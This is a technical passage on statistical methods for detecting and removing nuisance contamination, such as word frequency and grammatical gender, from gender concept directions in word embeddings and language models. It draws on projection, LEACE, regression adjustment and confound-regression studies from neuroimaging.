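*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a stricter shuffle, which keeps the vectors of one small hierarchy together and changes only which vector belongs to which position. The equivalent for control pairs is to keep every pair and repeatedly swap the order of its two words at random. This shows how far from zero the mean of those pairs would lie by chance, without assuming a normal distribution.

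A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times the chance level in LLaMA-2, yet it looks almost blank on a heatmap that runs from 0 to 1. A component with that cosine makes up 1% of the direction's squared length. That may be harmless, but Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15% of a steering vector's squared length produced nearly all of the vector's effect on answer letters.

### Control pairs that cancel or come from the wrong range

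Contamination from two nuisance attributes can cancel within each control pair. Suppose the coordinates are gender, rarity and word length, and the target pairs share the difference (1, 0.5, −0.5) because the female words on the list happen to be rarer and shorter. The direction is then (0.816, 0.408, −0.408), and a third of its squared length is nuisance. Rare words are usually longer, so a typical frequency control might have the difference (0, 2, 2). Its projection onto the direction is 0.816 − 0.816 = 0, so adding more pairs like it doesn't reveal the contamination. Two separate control lists do, one with length held fixed and the other with frequency held fixed. Their differences, (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), have projections of 0.816 and −0.816.

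Effects can also cancel between pairs. If, apart from noise, half of the control pairs project 0.9 and the other half −0.9, the mean is zero. The variance rises from 2 to 2.8, but with 32 pairs that increase is only about 1.6 standard errors. A better check is to plan the comparison in advance and report separate means for each group, such as nouns and verbs or male and female words.

Control pairs that cover an unrepresentative range of a nuisance can miss contamination when the nuisance's effect isn't proportional to its size. In Valentini and colleagues' shuffled corpora, for example, only frequent words had a strong male bias. A control list made of rarer words, such as murder/slaying, might show little of this bias, while the target list contains some of the most common words in English. The control pairs should therefore cover the same range of word frequencies as the target pairs,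 though the single-token requirement makes this harder.

Experiments with sentences have the same weakness. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, trained gender directions on sentences made from a few templates, such as "She took", where the next word should be "her". The method did well in his tests, which included harder sentences and French ones. He later added a note that it worked much worse on web text in which he had swapped pronouns and names, while a simpler method based on mean differences still worked reasonably well.

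### Planting a known amount of nuisance

Several of these errors can occur at once, so measuring the sensitivity of the whole test is safer than calculating it from assumptions. One way is to add known amounts of the nuisance to the target pairs and find the smallest amount the test detects.

1. Start with a target list that has passed the test.
2. In some of its pairs, replace the female word with a rarer word of the same gender, so that boy/girl becomes boy/lass. Use corpus counts to calculate how much this adds to the average frequency gap. Leave the replacement words out of the control list.
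3. Rebuild the direction and repeat the test without changing anything else.
4. Do this for several doses. At each dose, redraw the control pairs with replacement many times, vary which target pairs change, and record how often the test detects the contamination.
5. Report the smallest dose that it detects at least 80% of the time.

The table illustrates this with the larger numbers from the section on noise. The 11 target pairs share 10 units along gender, each replacement adds 5 units of frequency to its pair, and the members of each of the 32 control pairs are 5 units apart in frequency.

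| Target pairs changed | Average frequency dose | True cosine with frequency | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 7 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 9 | 4.1 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 11 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 92% |

The test reliably detects contamination only after nine of the 11 pairs have changed, when frequency makes up about 14% of the squared length of the shared difference. So "no contamination found" would mean here that the cosine is probably below 0.38. The first table's detectable cosine of 0.14 with 32 control pairs applies only to a direction without noise.

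The original list may already be contaminated by word frequency. To check, one can plant the nuisance in the opposite direction, replacing "boy" with "lad". If the test detects the planted nuisance only after an extra 3.1 units in one direction and 5.1 in the other, its sensitivity is the average, 4.1. Half the difference, 1.0, estimates the original contamination, which was too small for the test to detect.

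Few rare words for women are single tokens, so a list may run out of replacements. In that case, one can add the difference of a spare control pair to the difference of a target pair. If the pairs share a word, this is the same as replacing that word in the target pair, since the difference from boy to girl plus the difference from girl to lass equals the difference from boy to lass. If they don't, the spare pair adds its own noise, and the test will seem slightly less sensitive than it is.

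Longer lists reduce the smallest detectable dose. In this example, doubling the target list lowers it from a cosine of 0.38 to 0.29, doubling the control list lowers it to 0.28, and doubling both lowers it to 0.21.

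## Projecting out a measured nuisance direction

Rebuilding a concept direction from balanced target pairs removes contamination at its source, but suitable pairs don't always exist. For example, Spanish words for women are nearly all grammatically feminine, so Spanish word pairs can hardly separate the meaning "female" from feminine grammar. A researcher can then estimate the nuisance direction from other words and project it out of the concept direction.

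### Formulas for one nuisance and for several

Let $\hat z$ be an estimated nuisance direction, such as the mean difference of the frequency control pairs, and let $\langle u, v\rangle_M = u^\top M v$ be any inner product. For the ordinary dot product $M$ is the identity matrix, and for the causal inner product it is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. Projecting out the nuisance means subtracting the concept direction's component along $\hat z$:

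$$\bar\gamma_W' = \bar\gamma_W - \frac{\langle \bar\gamma_W, \hat z\rangle_M}{\langle \hat z, \hat z\rangle_M}\,\hat z.$$

In the running example, the gender direction is (0.894, 0.447) and the frequency controls differ by (0, 2). The fraction is 0.894/4 = 0.224, so the formula subtracts (0, 0.447). That leaves (0.894, 0), which rescales to the true gender axis, (1, 0). Applying the formula to every word vector and then averaging the pair differences gives the same direction, because the formula is linear.

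Subtracting several nuisances one after another goes wrong if their directions overlap. An earlier example had the coordinates gender, rarity and word length, and a gender direction of (0.816, 0.408, −0.408). Suppose the frequency controls have the difference (0, 1, 1) and the length controls have (0, 0, 1). The gender direction has no component along (0, 1, 1), so the frequency step changes nothing. The length step then leaves (0.816, 0.408, 0), with all of the rarity still in it. To avoid this, one puts the nuisance directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $N$ and removes them together:

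$$\bar\gamma_W' = \bar\gamma_W - N\,(N^\top M N)^{-1} N^\top M\,\bar\gamma_W.$$

The inverse in the middle corrects for the overlap, and in the example the result is (0.816, 0, 0). The inverse doesn't exist if one direction is a combination of the others. For example, English⇒German would be a combination of English⇒French and French⇒German. A pseudoinverse works in this case because it ignores the redundant direction.

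The inner product determines how much of $\hat z$ the formula subtracts. Suppose gender $w$ and frequency $z$ have length one and are orthogonal under the causal inner product, but have an ordinary dot product of 0.3. The contaminated direction is $w + 0.5z$. With the causal inner product, the formula subtracts $0.5z$ and leaves $w$. With the ordinary dot product, it subtracts $0.8z$ and leaves $w - 0.3z$, which points partly towards common words. As with the projection test, the ordinary dot product is still the right choice for someone who steers with the raw direction.

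*LEACE* (2023) provides an argument for the causal formula that doesn't depend on causal separability. It studies concept erasure, which means changing a set of vectors so that no linear classifier can predict some attribute from them. It proves that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean vector, and finds the map that equalizes the means while moving the vectors as little as possible. The map whitens the vectors, projects out the whitened differences between class means, and undoes the whitening. For an attribute with two values, this map is the one-nuisance formula with the inverse covariance of the vectors as $M$ and the difference between the two class means as $\hat z$. For unembedding vectors, that $M$ is the causal inner product.

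Control pairs are still a better source for $\hat z$ than class means. Frequent and rare words also differ on average in topic and part of speech, so erasing the difference between their means would remove some information about both.

### How much contamination stays

An estimated nuisance direction is never exactly the true one. Let both have length one and let their cosine be $r$. If the concept direction contains a contamination $b\,z$, the formula subtracts $b\,r\,\hat z$, and the remainder has a squared length of

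$$\|b\,z - b\,r\,\hat z\|^2 = b^2(1 - r^2).$$

At $r = 0.9$, 19% of the contamination remains, and the projection of a control pair that differs along the true frequency axis also falls to 19% of its former value. In the running example, the cosine between the gender direction and the frequency axis drops from 0.447 to 0.093, and the gender direction's angle to the true gender axis drops from 27 degrees to 12. The angle doesn't shrink further because the subtraction also adds a small component along the error in $\hat z$.

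The control pairs provide an estimate of $r$. The earlier noise correction estimates the squared length of the difference they share, and dividing that by the squared length of their mean difference gives $r^2$. With the moderate noise assumed earlier for the running example, 32 control pairs give $r^2 = 4/4.31 \approx 0.93$, so 7% of the contamination remains.

If the pairs are as noisy as two random words in LLaMA-2, the result is far worse. The mean of 32 pairs then has a noise component about 16 long, and if the members of each pair are 5 units apart in frequency, $r^2$ is 25/281, or 0.09. Projecting out this direction would leave 91% of the contamination in place. Reaching $r = 0.9$ would take about 1,400 pairs. This noise level is an upper limit, but removal still needs many more pairs than detection, because the projection test averages one number per pair, while removal requires estimating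 the nuisance direction in all 4,096 dimensions.

A researcher with a short list can subtract more by changing the formula's denominator, here from 281 to 25, the estimated squared length of the shared difference. This removes the contamination completely on average, but it adds noise, which in this example would lower the direction's cosine with the true gender axis from 0.34 to 0.30. With only 32 pairs, the amount subtracted could also easily be wrong by a third.

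### Removing part of the target

Projecting out the nuisance damages the concept direction if the concept and nuisance really overlap. In the earlier case of a true gender axis at (0.894, 0.447), projection removes a fifth of the axis's squared length and leaves (1, 0) after rescaling. The same calculation repaired the contaminated direction, so it can't be used to determine whether an overlap is real or due to contamination.

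A few target pairs matched for frequency can show whether the original direction's overlap with the frequency direction is contamination or real. If the original direction was contaminated, a matched pair has the difference (1, 0), and its projection rises from 0.894 to 1 after the adjustment. If the overlap is real, the pair's difference is (0.894, 0.447), and its projection falls from 1 to 0.894. There may be too few matched pairs to build a direction but still enough for this comparison. Ordinary target pairs can't distinguish the two cases, because their projections fall by the same proportion in both.

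Two papers propose ways to protect the target during removal. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) first subtracts from the directions to be erased any component in the span of the directions to be kept, then projects out what remains. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses an oblique projection that makes the vectors uncorrelated with the unwanted attribute without changing their covariance with the wanted one.

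Both methods need a clean version of the target to protect, and a researcher with a contaminated direction doesn't have one. In the running example, protecting the estimated direction (0.894, 0.447) turns the frequency axis (0, 1) into (−0.4, 0.8). This vector is orthogonal to the estimated direction, so projecting it out leaves the estimated direction unchanged and still contaminated.

### Grammatical gender as the nuisance

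The fullest example of the method concerns languages in which every noun has a gender. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) looked for a direction in Spanish and French FastText embeddings that captured semantic gender, the difference between "hombre" (man) and "mujer" (woman), but not grammatical gender, which makes "agua" (water) feminine.

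For semantic gender, they took the main direction of variation among the differences between gender pairs. For grammatical gender, the nuisance, they applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, because most nouns have no counterpart in the other grammatical gender to pair with. LDA finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. In five-fold cross-validation, it predicted a noun's grammatical gender with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French.

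The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, and Zhou and colleagues projected the grammatical one out of the semantic one. This removes 15% of the semantic direction's squared length and turns it by 23 degrees. Whether that was the right amount depends on where the overlap came from. "Mujer" and "hombre" differ in grammar as well as meaning, so grammatical gender probably did contaminate the semantic direction, and removing that part is correct. But Zhou and colleagues list "woman" among their examples of grammatically gendered nouns, so their noun set is not a pure control. The grammatical direction therefore probably contains some semantic gender, which the projection also removed.

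In Zhou and colleagues' plot of Spanish words, inanimate nouns such as "map" and "spoon" lie near zero on the adjusted direction, as they should, but these nouns may have been among the 6,000 used to fit the grammatical direction. They then used the adjusted direction to reduce gender bias in the embeddings, but didn't compare the results with those for the unadjusted direction, so the benefit of the projection is unknown.

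Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, avoided the problem with "woman" by deleting nouns for people and animals, using a published word list and, for every language but German, the WordNet database. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, on 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of five languages. It classified more than 96% of them correctly. After they projected out its direction once, a retrained classifier still averaged 75% accuracy, so they repeated this for up to 15 rounds, until accuracy approached 50%.

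The theorem in *LEACE* explains why one round wasn't enough. Gender remains predictable until the masculine and feminine nouns have the same mean, so the direction to remove is the difference between the two means. A classifier's direction usually differs from this one because it gives less weight to axes along which the words vary a lot. As an invented example, suppose the two means differ by (1, 1) and the words have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The LDA direction is then (0.994, 0.110), almost parallel to the first axis. Projecting it out leaves a difference of (−0.10, 0.88) between the means, which the next classifier can use.

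### Comparing estimators and contexts

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) compares these estimators directly. Xiao and Li built lists of 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns and removed words for humans, occupations, relatives and animals by hand. They placed each noun in ten neutral template sentences and, separately, in sentences from Wikipedia, and took its vector from the model's last layer. They used three language models per language, two of them multilingual.

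They estimated the grammatical direction with LDA, an SVM, and the difference between the masculine and feminine means, which they call the centroid estimator. The noun reduction score is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that the projection removes. They held out a fifth of the nouns for testing each time. To check for over-removal, they measured how much of the gap within 100 pairs of occupation words, such as actor/actriz, survives. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

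| Estimator | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Combined (harmonic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| SVM | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| LDA | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li attribute the centroid's advantage to averaging, which makes it less sensitive to noise in individual nouns. The theorem about class means offers a simpler explanation, since the centroid is the only one of the three that estimates the difference between the means. LDA's high preservation score doesn't show that it works well, because a method that removed nothing would score 1.

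The paper describes the scores in two ways that can't both be right. In one passage, Xiao and Li remove each word's component along the grammatical direction and then measure the gap between masculine and feminine words along that same direction. That gap would always be zero, even for held-out words, so every noun reduction score would be 1 and every preservation score 0. But the published preservation scores for the centroid range from 0.729 to 0.926. In a later passage, they measure the noun gap along the semantic gender direction, which fits the published scores and is presumably what they did. The noun score is then a real test of the projection on held-out nouns.

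The preservation score is harder to interpret. Actor and actriz differ in both grammatical and semantic gender, so a correct adjustment should shrink the gap between them somewhat. A score of 0.82 could mean that the projection removed a little semantic gender, or only grammatical gender.

Xiao and Li conclude that template sentences give better directions than natural text. Templates scored higher on noun reduction in all six combinations of language and model, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, but higher on the combined score in only three. Giving less weight to nouns with strong male or female associations lowered noun reduction in most settings, by up to 15 points.

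### Removing word frequency without measuring it

Wang and colleagues used projection to reduce the effect of word frequency. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy", the boy/girl difference changed in direction as well as length. Its cosines with the other gender pairs changed more than the cosines among those pairs did. Doubling the sentences containing "daughter" had a similar effect on daughter/son.

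Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first subtracts a frequency component from all word vectors. It then applies Hard Debias, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which estimates a gender direction and removes it from words that should be neutral. Earlier research had found that the directions along which word embeddings vary most, their principal components, largely encode frequency. To choose among these components, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

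1. Take the 500 words that lean most strongly male and the 500 that lean most strongly female in the original embeddings.
2. Remove one principal component from their vectors and apply Hard Debias.
3. Let a clustering algorithm sort the 1,000 words into two groups, and measure how well the groups match the male and female labels.
4. Repeat this for each component, and keep the one whose removal makes the match worst.

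The procedure picked the second component in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec, but no step used word counts. Removing a component that carried gender associations would also make the words harder to sort, so the chosen component could be a second gender direction instead of a frequency direction. Projecting frequency control pairs onto it would have been a simple check.

The choice of component also affects how to read the results for GloVe. Lower is better in every row except the last.

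| Measure | Original | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, top 100 words | 100.0% | 59.0% | 51.5% |
| Clustering accuracy, top 500 words | 100.0% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Clustering accuracy, top 1,000 words | 100.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Pronoun gap, sentence type 1 | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Pronoun gap, sentence type 2 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Association test, career/family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
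| Association test, maths/arts | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Association test, science/arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Analogies solved | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

Wang and colleagues chose the component that minimised the quantity in the clustering rows, so a low value there is weak evidence. The pronoun gap is independent of that choice. It is the difference in how well a system links pronouns to occupations between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradict one, and Double-Hard Debias reduced it substantially. The extra step made almost no difference on the association test, which measures how much closer one group of words is to male names than another group is.

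So removing the component probably helped, at little cost to the embeddings' general quality. It remains unclear whether it helped by removing frequency.

### Re-testing on pairs that played no part in the fit

After projecting out a nuisance direction, a researcher will want to repeat the projection test. Repeating it with the same control pairs is circular. If $\hat z$ is the mean of the control differences $c_j$, the mean projection onto the adjusted direction is

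$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \langle \bar\gamma_W', c_j\rangle_M = \langle \bar\gamma_W', \hat z\rangle_M = 0,$$

whatever the pairs contain. In the example with LLaMA-2's noise level, the old pairs would average exactly zero while new frequency pairs would still show 91% of the original contamination.

Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, applied the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to inanimate Italian nouns, which reduced every noun's projection onto the gender direction to zero. Before this, the average cosine similarity between nouns of the same gender was 0.057 higher than between nouns of different genders. Afterwards the gap was still 0.049, compared with 0.009 for the English translations, which have no grammatical gender. Some gender information therefore remained outside the removed direction,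 and the same problem applies to unmeasured confounds.

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan checked their removal on noun pairs that come close to control pairs for grammatical gender. The nouns in each pair have similar meanings and opposite genders, such as the Italian words for molecule and atom, and come from a standard list of word similarities. They measured how much more strongly the feminine nouns were associated with words like "mother" than the masculine ones were. Before removal, the effect size was between 1.55 and 1.85 in all five languages. Afterwards it was 0.40 in French, 0.30 in German and 0.58 in Italian, but still 1.34 in Polish and 1.23 in Spanish. Classification accuracy had approached chance in all five languages, so it did not reveal the large effects that remained in Polish and Spanish.

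With a single control list, one can split the pairs into five groups, keeping pairs that share a word together, then estimate $\hat z$ from four groups, test the adjusted direction on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. The final direction can use all the pairs, in which case these tests slightly overestimate the contamination that remains. Held-out pairs may still share a flaw with the rest of the list, such as the difference in intensity in bad/terrible, that $\hat z$ has picked up along with frequency. A second list from another source is a stricter test. For example, if the first list came from ChatGPT, the second could consist of exact synonyms.

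## Regressing out nuisance differences pair by pair

Projecting out a nuisance direction removes everything a concept direction has along it, however much or little the target pairs differ in the nuisance. Regression uses the size of that difference. For each target pair, a researcher counts how much rarer the second word is than the first, in tenfold steps of the corpus counts, and fits

$$d_i = \alpha + \beta\,g_i + e_i.$$

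Here $d_i$ is the vector difference of pair $i$, $g_i$ is its frequency gap, and $e_i$ is the residual. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are vectors, and ordinary least squares fits each of their 4,096 coordinates separately, using the same gaps. The slope $\beta$ is the change in the pair difference for each tenfold increase in rarity. The intercept $\alpha$ is the predicted difference for a pair with no frequency gap, and after rescaling it is the adjusted concept direction.

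Other nuisance attributes can be added as further terms. A suffix term could be 1 for lion/lioness, 0 for bull/cow and −1 for widow/widower. If the suffix is the only attribute in the fit and no pair has the value −1, the intercept is the mean difference over the pairs without a suffix, so dropping the other pairs would give the same intercept.

In the running example, let the four target pairs have frequency gaps of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and let each unit of gap add 0.5 along the frequency axis. The differences are then (1, 0.2), (1, 0.4), (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.8), and their mean is still (1, 0.5). The fitted slope is (0, 0.5). The intercept is the mean difference minus the slope times the mean gap, which is 1:

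$$\alpha = (1,\ 0.5) - 1 \times (0,\ 0.5) = (1,\ 0).$$

Some software subtracts the mean from each predictor before fitting. The intercept is then the plain mean, (1, 0.5), with all of its contamination.

Regression also preserves any real overlap between the gender and frequency directions. Suppose the true gender axis is (0.894, 0.447) and the frequency gaps add to it as before. The mean difference is then (0.894, 0.947). Subtracting the fitted frequency effect recovers (0.894, 0.447), whereas projecting out frequency would leave (0.894, 0). The regression also doesn't need an inner product, because it fits each coordinate separately.

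### The intercept as a weighted average

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows how the fit uses each pair. It states that a predictor's coefficient in a multiple regression stays the same if we first regress the other predictors out of that predictor and then use it alone. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the theorem, and *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that it is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. The theorem therefore applies to word lists, even though they are not random samples.

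The predictor of interest here is a column of ones, because the intercept enters every pair once. Regressing the ones on the four gaps, with no intercept, predicts 0.833 times the gap and leaves 0.667, 0.333, 0 and −0.333. Only this step is essential: *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that one must adjust the predictor but need not adjust the outcome, so the pair differences can stay as they are. Dividing the four leftovers by the sum of their squares, 0.667, gives each pair's weight in the intercept:

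$$1\,(1, 0.2) + 0.5\,(1, 0.4) + 0\,(1, 0.6) - 0.5\,(1, 0.8) = (1,\ 0).$$

The weights sum to 1, and the weighted frequency gaps sum to 0. The regression therefore balances the list for frequency by reweighting its pairs. A researcher with more words to choose from would replace some of the pairs instead.

The regression makes the direction noisier. All four gaps are positive, so the fit has to extrapolate to a gap of zero, and it gives the pair with the largest gap a negative weight. The squared weights sum to 1.5, compared with 0.25 for a plain average, so the noise in the direction has six times the variance. The factor is the same for a longer list whose gaps have the same mean and spread, so a regression on 11 such pairs gives a direction about as noisy as a plain average of two.

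At the noise level assumed earlier for LLaMA-2, with 10 units of gender and 5 of frequency in each pair, the plain mean of 11 pairs has a cosine of 0.34 with the true gender axis, while the regression intercept has a cosine of only 0.15. Adding pairs in which the male word is rarer would help more than adding pairs in which the female word is rarer, because the data would then include frequency gaps on both sides of zero.

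### When every pair has the same gap

If every gap equals 1, all four differences are (1, 0.5) and the regression cannot separate the intercept from the slope. The fit requires only that $\alpha + \beta = (1, 0.5)$. An intercept of (1, 0) with a slope of (0, 0.5) satisfies this, as does an intercept of (1, 0.5) with a slope of zero. The column of gaps is identical to the column of ones, so regressing one on the other leaves no residual. Sood's correlation check fails on such a list for the same reason.

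Adding control pairs solves this. One stacks both lists in a single regression,

$$d_i = \alpha\,t_i + \beta\,g_i + e_i,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for target pairs and 0 for control pairs, and there is no other intercept. A control pair with a gap of 4 and a difference of (0, 2) requires $4\beta = (0, 2)$. The slope is then (0, 0.5), and the target pairs give an intercept of (1, 0).

Controls also reduce the noise, even when the target gaps vary enough that the regression doesn't need them. The table shows the noise variance in each coordinate of the direction, as a multiple of the noise variance in one pair.

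| Pairs in the fit | Noise variance | Frequency left in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four target pairs, plain mean | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Four target pairs, gaps 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.50 | 0 |
| The same, plus one control pair with gap 4 | 0.31 | 0 |
| The same, plus four control pairs with gap 4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Four target pairs with gap 1, plus one control pair with gap 4 | 0.31 | 0 |

With LLaMA-2's noise level, 11 target pairs, and 32 control pairs whose words are 5 units apart in frequency, the stacked regression gives a direction with a cosine of 0.30 with the gender axis, still below the contaminated mean's 0.34. The regression adds noise, but that noise is spread over 4,096 dimensions, while the error along the frequency axis falls from 5 units to about half a unit. The adjusted direction is therefore much better if the concern is that the direction responds to rare words.

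The regression assumes that the nuisance has the same effect in target and control pairs. Suppose each unit of frequency gap adds 0.5 along the frequency axis for pairs like boy/lad but only 0.3 for pairs like king/queen. The target pairs then have the difference (1, 0.3), the regression subtracts (0, 0.5), and the result is (1, −0.2), which has a component towards common words. The effect of frequency can also vary across the frequency range, as it did in Valentini and colleagues' shuffled corpora.

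If the target gaps vary, one can check the assumption by fitting a slope to each list and comparing the slopes. Projecting all the differences onto the mean control difference first helps because the comparison then uses one number per pair. With 11 target pairs, this check will catch only large discrepancies.

The stacked regression works better than projection when the control pair drifts slightly towards female. If the pair's difference is (0.2, 2), the slope becomes (0.05, 0.5) and the intercept becomes (0.95, 0), which is too short but points in the right direction. Projecting out (0.2, 2) would give (0.94, −0.09), which is about 6 degrees off.

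### Errors in the measured gaps

A corpus count only approximates how often the model saw a word in training, because the corpus may differ from the training data and a token like "est" also occurs inside other words. Random errors in the measured gaps inflate their variance without changing their covariance with the pair differences, so the fitted slope shrinks. If the gaps have a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variance reflects real differences, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The mean gap is still 1, so the intercept keeps a frequency component of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The intercept's cosine with the frequency axis is then 0.148, compared with 0.447 without the regression.

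Adding target pairs doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show how this problem can produce spurious findings in regressions. In their simulated example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days, and over 120 days the two have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, only reduces it to 0.33. When they ran the simulation 10,000 times, a significant but spurious link remained in 92% of the runs.

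Their error rates rise with the sample size. A predictor with no effect of its own should appear significant 5% of the time. With 30 observations, strong correlations and a reliability of 0.4, it does so 12% of the time. With 30,000 observations and much weaker correlations, the rate is 76%, and even at a reliability of 0.8 it is 25%. Word lists are tiny by comparison, so a test on one list will seldom give a false positive for this reason, but the 0.15 is still in the direction.

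Control pairs with large gaps protect best against the shrinkage of the slope caused by measurement error. In the example, a reliability of 0.7 means that the errors in the gaps have a variance of about 0.086, which is large relative to the target gaps' own variance of 0.2. In a list of control pairs with a true gap of 4, the same errors shrink the slope by only half a percent. This assumes that the researcher did not pick the control pairs for their large measured gaps, because that selection favours pairs whose count errors happen to widen the gap. Counts from a second corpus would give less biased gaps for pairs selected this way.

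A second corpus also gives an estimate of the reliability, because the correlation between the two sets of gaps equals the reliability if the errors in the counts are independent and both sets are equally reliable. With only one measure, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. Dividing the fitted slope of 0.35 by reliabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives slopes of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.39, which leave frequency components of −0.20, 0 and 0.11. If a conclusion about gender holds for all three directions, it doesn't depend much on the errors in the counts.

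### Confound regression in brain decoding

Neuroscientists have more experience with this kind of adjustment. In decoding studies, they train a classifier to predict something about a person or a stimulus from brain data, and they often regress a confound out of the data first. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested how well that works. They trained classifiers to predict the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

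They first regressed each voxel (a small cube of the scan) on brain size, using all 217 people, and then cross-validated a classifier on the residuals. The classifier did significantly worse than chance in every analysis of white matter and some analyses of grey matter. In simulations with no signal, accuracy fell as the number of features and the confound's correlation with the target increased. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, the classifier got every case wrong.

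The regression had removed too much, leaving the correlations between voxels and gender closer to zero than chance alone would. If a voxel's correlation with gender is almost exactly zero in the whole sample but positive among the people used for training, it has to be negative among the rest, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. When Snoek and colleagues estimated the regression on the training people only and applied it to the test people, accuracy was at chance in the simulations without signal. On the real scans, it was above chance but below the uncorrected results. They suspect that estimating the regression on the whole sample explains a 2013 finding by Todd and colleagues, in which task rules could no longer be decoded after reaction times were regressed out.

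Balancing the sample by dropping people erred in the other direction, because accuracy should have fallen but rose in many of the analyses. Making brain size and gender nearly uncorrelated required discarding 46% of the people in the grey-matter data, and the discarded people were the hard ones to classify. In a simulation chosen to make the effect visible, the classifier got about 75% of the discarded cases wrong, compared with 20% of the retained ones. The 2019 journal version concludes that, of the methods tested, only cross-validated regression appears to control for confounds properly.

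Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found that regressing out a confound can add information about it, even with cross-validation. On ten standard datasets, they used the target itself as the confound, so regressing it out should have ruined the predictions. It did for linear models, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, improved on seven of the ten datasets, and single decision trees improved on eight.

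In one dataset about bank customers, the regression raised a decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. When the features were shuffled beforehand, which destroys any real signal, the AUROC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it. The regression subtracts a slightly different amount from each group. When a feature takes only a few distinct values, this shifts them by a tiny amount specific to each group, and a decision tree can use the shift to identify the group. Skewed features can cause a similar problem.

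The same thing happened in a clinical dataset of 126 people with 6,016 speech features. A random forest that distinguished people with ADHD from healthy controls had an AUROC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after Hamdan and colleagues regressed out age, sex, education and depression scores. Regressing out depression alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the features were also shuffled. Estimating the slopes only on the healthy controls, which is the counterpart of estimating $\beta$ only on control pairs, didn't prevent the leak.

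*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a milder case in a fairly small dataset with many features. Removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions, which the paper also attributes to leakage.

### What carries over to word pairs

Brain-decoding researchers include an intercept in the regression, discard it and keep the residuals. With word pairs, however, the intercept is the estimate of the concept direction, so copying the brain-decoding procedure and averaging the target pairs' residuals gives a vector of exact zeros.

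The rule about held-out data applies here too, but the bias is in the opposite direction and the usual fix doesn't work. Suppose 11 pairs share nothing, with LLaMA-2's noise level and gaps spread as in the running example. If a researcher fits the slope on all 11 and subtracts $\beta g_i$ from every difference, each adjusted pair projects about 56 units onto the mean of the other ten, because they all contain the same error in the slope. Real gender pairs were assumed to share only 10 units. Refitting the slope without the held-out pair, as in brain decoding, gives about 58, since the adjusted pair and the intercept still share the error. Fitting the regression on the other ten pairs and projecting the held-out pair's original difference onto the intercept removes the bias, so the projection averages zero if the pairs share nothing.

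Brain studies with few items show how to organise such a check. *Family lexicon*, which relates language models to brain responses to familiar people and places, uses every possible pair of stimuli in turn as the test set and estimates the effect of name length from the remaining stimuli only. With word lists, pairs that share a word must again be left out together.

Leakage is a smaller concern. Hamdan and colleagues found none with linear models, and a weighted average of pair differences is linear. Leakage could become a problem if someone regresses frequency out of the word vectors and then trains a neural network on them to classify words by gender. One can test for it by shuffling which vector belongs to which word, repeating the whole procedure, and checking whether accuracy falls to chance. Accuracy at chance doesn't rule out leakage, because shuffling missed the leak in one of Hamdan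 and colleagues' simulations.

The number of nuisance attributes matters more with 11 pairs than with thousands of people. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that ordinary regression adjusts well only when there are few predictors relative to observations. Each nuisance measure counts as a predictor, but the 4,096 dimensions don't, because each is a separate outcome. If five measures are regressed out of 11 pairs and the software is then given only the residuals, its standard errors are 29% too small by the correction in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*.

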